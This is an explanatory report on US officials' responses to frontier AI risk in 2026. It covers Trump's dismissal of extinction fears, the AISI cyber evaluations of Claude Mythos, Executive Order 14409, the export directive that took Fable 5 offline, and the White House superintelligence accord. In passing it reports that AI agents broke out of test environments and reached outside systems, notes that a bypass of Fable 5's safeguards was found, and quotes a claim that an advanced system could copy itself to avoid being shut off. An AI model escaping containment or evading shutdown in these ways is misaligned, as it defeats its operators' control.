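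Cowen's endorsement was slightly narrower than his headline. He was pleased with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, but did not think it supported the more extreme predictions about AI, "whether destructive or utopian".

Sacks later put more weight on motives. Platformer quotes him describing a "doomer industrial complex" whose "fearmongering" served a strategy of regulatory capture.

### Trump in September 2026

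In May 2026, Platformer wrote that officials were abandoning this dismissive attitude because of Mythos. The president's remarks in September suggest that he was not abandoning it.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Business Standard. He was concerned instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted his answer with a comment by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity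 within a decade was "not unreasonable".

In another exchange that week, Trump said, "It's going to be fine," according to the Los Angeles Times. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." He seems to have meant some kind of off switch. Coxon told CBS News that unplugging an advanced system might not work, because it could already have copied itself to other computers.

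On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to slow down. According to indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, he wrote that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six months to a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force.

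On Monday 14 September, Trump published six posts on the subject, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. In the longest, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also claimed that Xi Jinping, the president of China, had recently promised not to hinder AI in any way. Stan notes that Trump gave no source for this.

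In another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities", according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He described this idea as "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the people warning about AI and objecting to data centres were the same people who had warned about climate change, and called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". In a further post he blamed Democrats for the "hoax".

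*I am the Hoax Buster*, an Axios article (Basu, 2026), reported that Trump also called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" that day and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, during an on-stage interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Over a speakerphone, Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

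Sacks, who still advised the president, had said something similar the week before, when he and his co-hosts on the podcast that runs the summit suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. They connected it to the coming elections and to the threat that open models posed to the leading companies, according to Basu.

In Paris, Vance had said he suspected that large companies asked for regulation because it would protect them, whereas Trump's question about bankruptcy suggested that it could destroy them. The same regulation is unlikely to do both. If Trump was right, the executives were asking for something against their own interests, which would make them more credible. Trump's own incentives are also open to question. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that, according to his 2026 financial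 disclosures, he had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

### Replies to the word "hoax"

Calling the warnings a hoax means accusing someone of deliberate deception, which goes further than alleging a mistake or exaggeration. Trump blamed Democrats and unnamed people working against the United States, but the warnings that started the argument came from employees and executives of AI companies. At least some of them appear to have been sincere, since Coxon had resigned and Vance described Amodei as "very earnest" that week.

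Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, offered a milder interpretation on 15 September. He said that Trump was referring to a familiar pattern in which the media and social media get "spun up" and everyone says that "we're all … going to be dead in 10 years". According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson said this prediction was what Trump meant by a hoax. However, the best-known estimate in the debate put the chance of everyone dying within a decade above 10%. It came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend). If the chance were close to 10%, people would probably survive, but the risk would still be enormous.

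Truthout objected to the word "hoax", pointing out that Trump's examples of earlier hoaxes, which were the Russia investigation, the impeachments and climate change, were not hoaxes either. It also criticised him for talking about science-fiction robots while ignoring the use of AI in warfare and surveillance.

Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the industry's leaders "self-interested billionaires" whose word people could not trust, but said people should believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation. Greer's statement, which Truthout quoted, is a useful reply to the charge of a hoax because a warning can be true even when it benefits the people giving it.

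Coxon restated his position on the evening of 15 September, the day after Trump's posts. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian article based on a report in The Guardian, reports that he said a slower pace could reduce the risk to zero, but only with radical action. He admitted that it was very hard to describe specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that he needed to work on explaining this. The admission weakens the public case for extinction risk and makes the warnings easier to dismiss, but it is not evidence of deception.

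A few days before the posts, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government", which was worried about cyberattacks and national security. He said the question was whether policy was changing fast enough. The worry he described is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that a robot takeover and "all other things bad" about AI were a hoax.

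### Three claims that need different evidence

The officials' statements are easier to assess once they are sorted by what they claim.

| Official | The danger is not real | The danger is manageable | Regulation would make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Calls an AI takeover a hoax | "We'll always have something to stop them" | Says it could bankrupt the industry |
| Vance | Rejects a robot takeover, but accepts the risk of hacking | Wants better cyber defences | Says a "massive new regulatory regime" could worsen the problem |
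| Sacks | Rejects a runaway superintelligence | Relies on competition to spread power | Fears government censorship and control |
| Kratsios | Calls the risks "speculative" | Wants rules for particular sectors and uses | Says a focus on safety protects incumbents and encourages central control |

Whether the danger is real and whether a new law would help are separate questions that need different evidence. A test showing that a model can help build a weapon would be evidence that the danger is real, but it would not settle whether a law would help. Someone can accept every warning the researchers have made and still oppose their proposals because they think regulation usually backfires. A person who believes that regulation works well could also see no need for it here.

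Trump has made all three claims, but they are hard to reconcile. If an AI takeover is a hoax, there is nothing for his "little gear" to stop and no need for a very intelligent president as a guardrail. He most often repeats the claim that the danger is not real, which is also the hardest to defend because one credible route to catastrophe would refute it.

Kratsios argued mostly that regulation would do harm, which is probably the strongest part of the administration's case. Rules often burden small firms more than large ones, and governments can abuse powers they acquire in the name of safety. However, this is an argument about what governments should do, and it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. The worse the possible harm, the more damage from regulation a government should be willing to accept to prevent it.

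### How far Vance has moved

Vance remained suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called their requests a "Trojan horse". He told the New York Post on 14 September that he would oppose any arrangement that protected AI companies from antitrust law or let them act like a cartel. A Romanian summary of the interview, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), adds that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. He was much more worried about the gradual loss of privacy, and also about economic inequality, but he was willing to work with companies to reduce the risks.

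Vance also spoke at the summit in Los Angeles that week and gave Amodei a blunter answer. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. Vance probably did not mean this as policy, since he was rejecting calls to slow AI development at the time, and a literal stop would be more drastic than the slowdown Amodei had proposed. He was arguing that companies should take responsibility for what they build and not ask for a "one-world governance structure".

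In the same remarks, he said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei's concern was genuine and "not about regulatory capture". In Paris he had told governments to question the motives of large companies that asked for safety rules, but he now accepted that Amodei, the most prominent person asking for them, was sincere.

Vance also complained that companies were desperate for tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, but could not get access to them. The White House was partly responsible. According to Platformer, in May it had opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to Mythos instead of about 50, because it was worried about security.

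Vance made his fullest statement after the White House met with technology executives at the end of September. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he complained of "doomerism" and said that a *Terminator*-style machine takeover was "just not gonna happen". But he also said that hacking was the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far, and that some had a "remarkable ability" to help hackers break into systems. Most of the dangers he had described in Paris came from foreign governments and censors, but he was now describing one that came from the most advanced models themselves, including American ones.

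His view of regulation changed less. He said in September that rules "can actually make us safer" if they are careful and deliberate. This is consistent with his Paris speech, in which he attacked "excessive" regulation and called for international rules that would help AI to develop. Digi24 saw his willingness to consider a real risk as a break with Trump. The two men clearly differed on hacking but still agreed on extinction.

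Vance wanted to start with competition and existing product liability law, which lets people sue a company if its product harms them. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and build on it if it fails. Liability could give companies a good reason to prevent ordinary hacking damage, because they would have to pay for it. It gives them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, since there might be no survivors to sue and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

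## Officials who treat advanced AI as a security threat

The hacking abilities that Vance described in September had worried other officials since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Within three months the administration had arranged to test more companies' models before release, objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos and used export law in a way that took two models offline worldwide. The officials behind these steps mostly saw the strongest models as tools that enemies and criminals could misuse, and did not adopt the safety researchers' whole view of AI.

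### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before hackers had a similar tool. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as uniquely powerful, so the independent tests are better evidence than its own claims.

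*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second uses a "cyber range", a simulated network in which an attack needs many steps in the right order. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

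Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. About a month later, in May, AISI tested a newer version that completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Cooling Tower result is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because power grids and water systems depend on operational technology.

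However, AISI's test ranges are easier than real targets because no defenders respond to an attack and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated two skills that an attacker needs:

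- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear advance.
- **Finding new flaws.** Here the evidence was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

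Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". It expected that, with wide access, organisations would have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

Mythos was also part of a wider trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change. Officials therefore had good reason to expect other companies to have similar models soon.

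### The Treasury and the cyber director

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was the most forceful of these officials. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks in April to discuss Mythos. On Fox News in early May, Bessent called the model "a step change in the power of one large language model" and said that other companies would follow (Penley, 2026). AI security concerns the Treasury because an attack that stopped payments between banks could quickly damage the whole economy.

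Bessent also had an important ally in Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She had not usually been involved in AI policy, but she was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). At the same time, the group of officials most opposed to regulation was shrinking. Sacks had left his White House post in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave in June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was reportedly carrying on their work, including the campaign to override state AI laws.

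Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, are reputed to be the administration's most worried members, but they did not work together smoothly. E&E News reported, citing anonymous officials, that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system from Mythos. The two also disagreed about who was responsible for what. A Lawfare article criticised Cairncross's office for apparently failing to use its expertise to coordinate the government's response. However, Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order. Cairncross may have shared Bessent's concern even though they disagreed about speed and authority.

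The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was in a separate dispute with national security officials over who would control AI security. One insider told the Washington Post it was a "knife fight", according to a summary on MEXC, a cryptocurrency site. The policies that followed may therefore partly reflect a fight over which office gets to test a model, even among officials who agree that it is dangerous.

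### Early attempts to control access

The White House first tried to influence who could use Mythos. In late April, the press reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the original 50. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the administration was worried about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* adds that Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. If so, new customers might have left too little computing power for the government.

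Anthropic denied this. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that on 2 June Anthropic announced it was expanding access to about 200 organisations, far more than under the plan the White House had opposed. So the objection at most delayed wider access.

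Both sides had a reasonable argument. More users meant more chances for someone to steal or misuse the model, but also more hospitals, banks and utilities able to repair their systems before attackers caught up.

The government's use of Mythos conflicted with another of its policies. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work. Kahn dates this to early March, although some accounts say February. By April, officials were negotiating access to Mythos anyway (Axios,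 *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026), and the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Platformer reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Government lawyers kept defending the designation in court during this time.

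### CAISI's new testing agreements

CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under the agreements, CAISI would test the companies' models before release and research AI capabilities and security. It could also assess models after release, and companies could supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

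Tests are much more informative when testers have access to versions of a model without safeguards. A public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so an ordinary test partly measures how well its safeguards work. With the safeguards removed, testers can see what the model could do if someone stole it or got past them.

MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the old institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The 2026 testing programme was thus largely an expansion of one the administration had inherited. It remained voluntary, and the agreements gave CAISI no power to stop a release.

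### The order Trump would not sign

Some officials wanted more than voluntary agreements. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Other officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

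By late May, the draft order no longer included mandatory review. The version that reached Trump asked companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 90 days early and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The White House invited AI executives to an Oval Office signing ceremony on 21 May but abruptly cancelled it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had reportedly lobbied against the order overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted".

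Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, he said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and did not want to get in the way of that lead. He seems to have expected the review to slow companies down even though the draft made it voluntary.

He signed a nearly identical order in private twelve days later. The main change was to cut early access from 90 days to 30. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interpreted the cut as a likely compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and those who feared regulation would harm innovation.

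### Executive Order 14409

Like Biden's order, the one signed on 2 June addresses dangerous capabilities, but it uses a different method to select models and makes different requests of companies.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Interim test based on computing power used in training | "Covered frontier models" | "Covered frontier models", chosen by a classified test of cyber ability |
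| Companies' part | Mandatory reports | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Early government access | Not required | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Licence to release a model | Not required | Explicitly ruled out | Explicitly ruled out |

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the system. It works in stages:

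1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the development of a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
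4. The company and the government choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer much less. The order has no instructions for what to do if the tests reveal a serious danger. Officials could ask the company to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require it.

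A benchmark that tests a model's abilities directly should work better than Biden's computing-power threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* called the benchmark a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's order and said it could later support a mandatory system. The benchmark is narrower, though, since it measures only cyber capabilities.

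Other parts of the order are about defence. Bessent's department had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Agencies also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI tools for security. These measures would be useful even if no company volunteered a model for testing.

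The benchmark is secret because adversaries could use published tests to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, added that developers might not know in advance whether their models would qualify.

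The order classifies only the benchmark, but the White House also kept the voluntary framework secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that people outside the process did not know which models it covered.

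### How two models went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took much more forceful action under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

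The department had sent what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

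- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds have weaknesses. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that existing law does not. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

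The administration had made its own position harder in May 2025, when the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, that rule would have created an export category for the numbers that make up a trained model. Because of the rescission, the category was not available a year later.

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

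Accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 denied China very little. But this was the company's own testing, and public reports summarised by Mayer Brown described a more serious problem, in which users could reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not easily tell which account was closer to the truth.

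The department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic also trained an extra safeguard, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement supports restoring access, but because it covers the old safeguards too, it makes the original shutdown harder to justify.

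The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The government had shown that it could interrupt Anthropic's business overnight, and the company then promised it earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

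### Which dangers these officials accept

These officials most clearly accept the danger of cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409 focuses on them, and Bessent publicly warned about hackers getting into bank accounts. The officials also accept that foreign governments may steal or misuse American models, which was the stated reason for much of the export directive. Unlike many safety researchers, they tend to distinguish users by nationality. The licence requirement did not apply to Americans, even though an American criminal could do just as much damage with Fable 5 as a foreign one.

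Biological weapons get less attention. The 2025 Action Plan and CAISI's instructions both address the danger, but the June order does not mention biology, and a model that could help design a virus would count as a "covered frontier model" only if it was also good at hacking.

The order does not mention loss of control either. The closest it comes is a passage telling prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI agents to break into computers, which assumes a person is directing the agents. That assumption poorly describes the escape that OpenAI discovered the following month.

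The tests could still help measure the risk of losing control of AI. A system would probably need to be good at hacking to escape its operators, and the tests should show whether it is. They would not show whether the system tends to act against instructions, which Bengio and colleagues consider equally necessary for judging the danger. Officials in this camp have therefore accepted that AI could have the hacking ability it would probably need to escape, but they have not accepted loss of control as a risk.

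### Too weak, or already too strong

Several advocates of AI safety welcomed the June order but immediately asked for more. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called its provisions on testing and early access "positive steps forward". He and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit focused on AI's risks, wanted Congress to make the reviews mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted the same and already had a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to evaluate advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said the voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

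Opponents of regulation thought the same text gave the government too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that had praised Vance's Paris speech, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and feared that officials would extend their control from security to content. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Platformer raised a related concern that officials might block the release of models they considered "woke".

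The export directive made these fears more credible because it affected Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. He also speculated that some people worried about existential risk might welcome it, since it could slow AI development. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a munition.

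Many policy researchers objected mainly to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had created the worst kind of licensing, with no agreed threshold and no decision until after release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and noted that OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only".

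The order did not create a legal licensing requirement. A separate Just Security article argues that it could not have, because Trump cited no law that would allow one and the courts would quickly have blocked it. But the clause that rules out licensing applies only to its own section of the order. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law, or stop officials from asking a company to delay a model when both sides know what happened to Fable 5.

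Critics can therefore be right both that the policy is too weak and that it is too strong. Companies may legally decline to submit a dangerous model for evaluation, and those that cooperate can still have to withdraw a product overnight. Hawley's bill would address the first problem by making evaluation compulsory. Solving the second would also require published standards and a way to appeal, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for on the night it shut its models down.

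## The White House accord and company self-regulation

In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to supervise themselves, rather than choosing compulsory evaluation or published standards. David Sacks summarized the idea when he told them, "if you can't control it, then don't do it". In this view, the company that builds a model is responsible for keeping it safe, and the government acts if the company breaks an existing law.

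Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, expanded on the argument in a television interview on 12 October. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said companies must test their products before release and notify the government when problems arise. He added that any company that believed it was releasing something harmful and beyond its control should take its existing legal responsibilities seriously.

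There are practical reasons to rely on developers. They know their own models far better than any agency does, and CAISI's budget is small. A company can also stop a dangerous test within minutes, while an agency would first have to find out about it.

The trouble with Sacks's rule is that each company judges for itself whether it is in control. OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was secure until its agents broke out in July. A company that follows the rule can also lose customers to a competitor that takes a more generous view of its own risks. The rule would work better if companies ran similar checks and someone else could verify the results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes some progress towards similar checks, but less towards outside verification.

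### What the six companies promised

Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September. It consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. The text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

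1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Only this layer could stop an incident as it happens.
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. They could find, for example, that someone had switched off an alarm to speed up a test.
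3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. An outsider might notice a weakness that employees have grown used to or would rather not report.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find. This is mainly a protection against executives who ignore bad news.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected the accord's wording about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps whether or not the law required them.

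Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The four layers also don't specify how dangerous a model must be before the company has to hold it back. A company could monitor a model carefully, learn that it can help someone build a weapon, and still decide that the safeguards were good enough for release.

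The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Although Microsoft did not sign, it had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

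A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

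Failure could still have consequences outside the Accord. Officials could use other powers against a company, as they did when they sent Anthropic its export letter in June. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might also be breaking ordinary consumer law by deceiving its customers.

### The order that renamed AI

On the same day, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents, though not in statutes. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

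"Super Intelligence" covers the same technology as "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, adopts the existing legal definition of AI. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A program that recommends films probably meets this definition, although no researcher would call it superintelligent. An official who says Super Intelligence is safe could therefore be referring to almost anything from a spam filter to a frontier model.

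The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. By early December there was no public sign that he had submitted it, but he was required to send it only to Trump, so he may have done so privately.

The definition could matter more than the name. The current wording assumes that people set a system's objectives, so it poorly fits systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, which are the kind that most worry many safety researchers. A definition based on advanced capabilities could also help Congress write a law that covers frontier models but not film recommenders.

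On the day of the deadline, Trump was still promoting the name. He wrote that Securities and Exchange Commission chair Paul Atkins would "soon be making that term mandatory", but did not say who would have to use it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The commission would probably need a formal rulemaking to require this. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию*, citing Bloomberg, adds that forcing companies to use the term could violate the First Amendment.

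### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press. Vance and Bessent are members, as Carter reported, but four other officials lead it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how they divided the work.

| Leader | Main job | Responsibility on the Force |
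|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the Force and helps to lead a working group on the Accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response |
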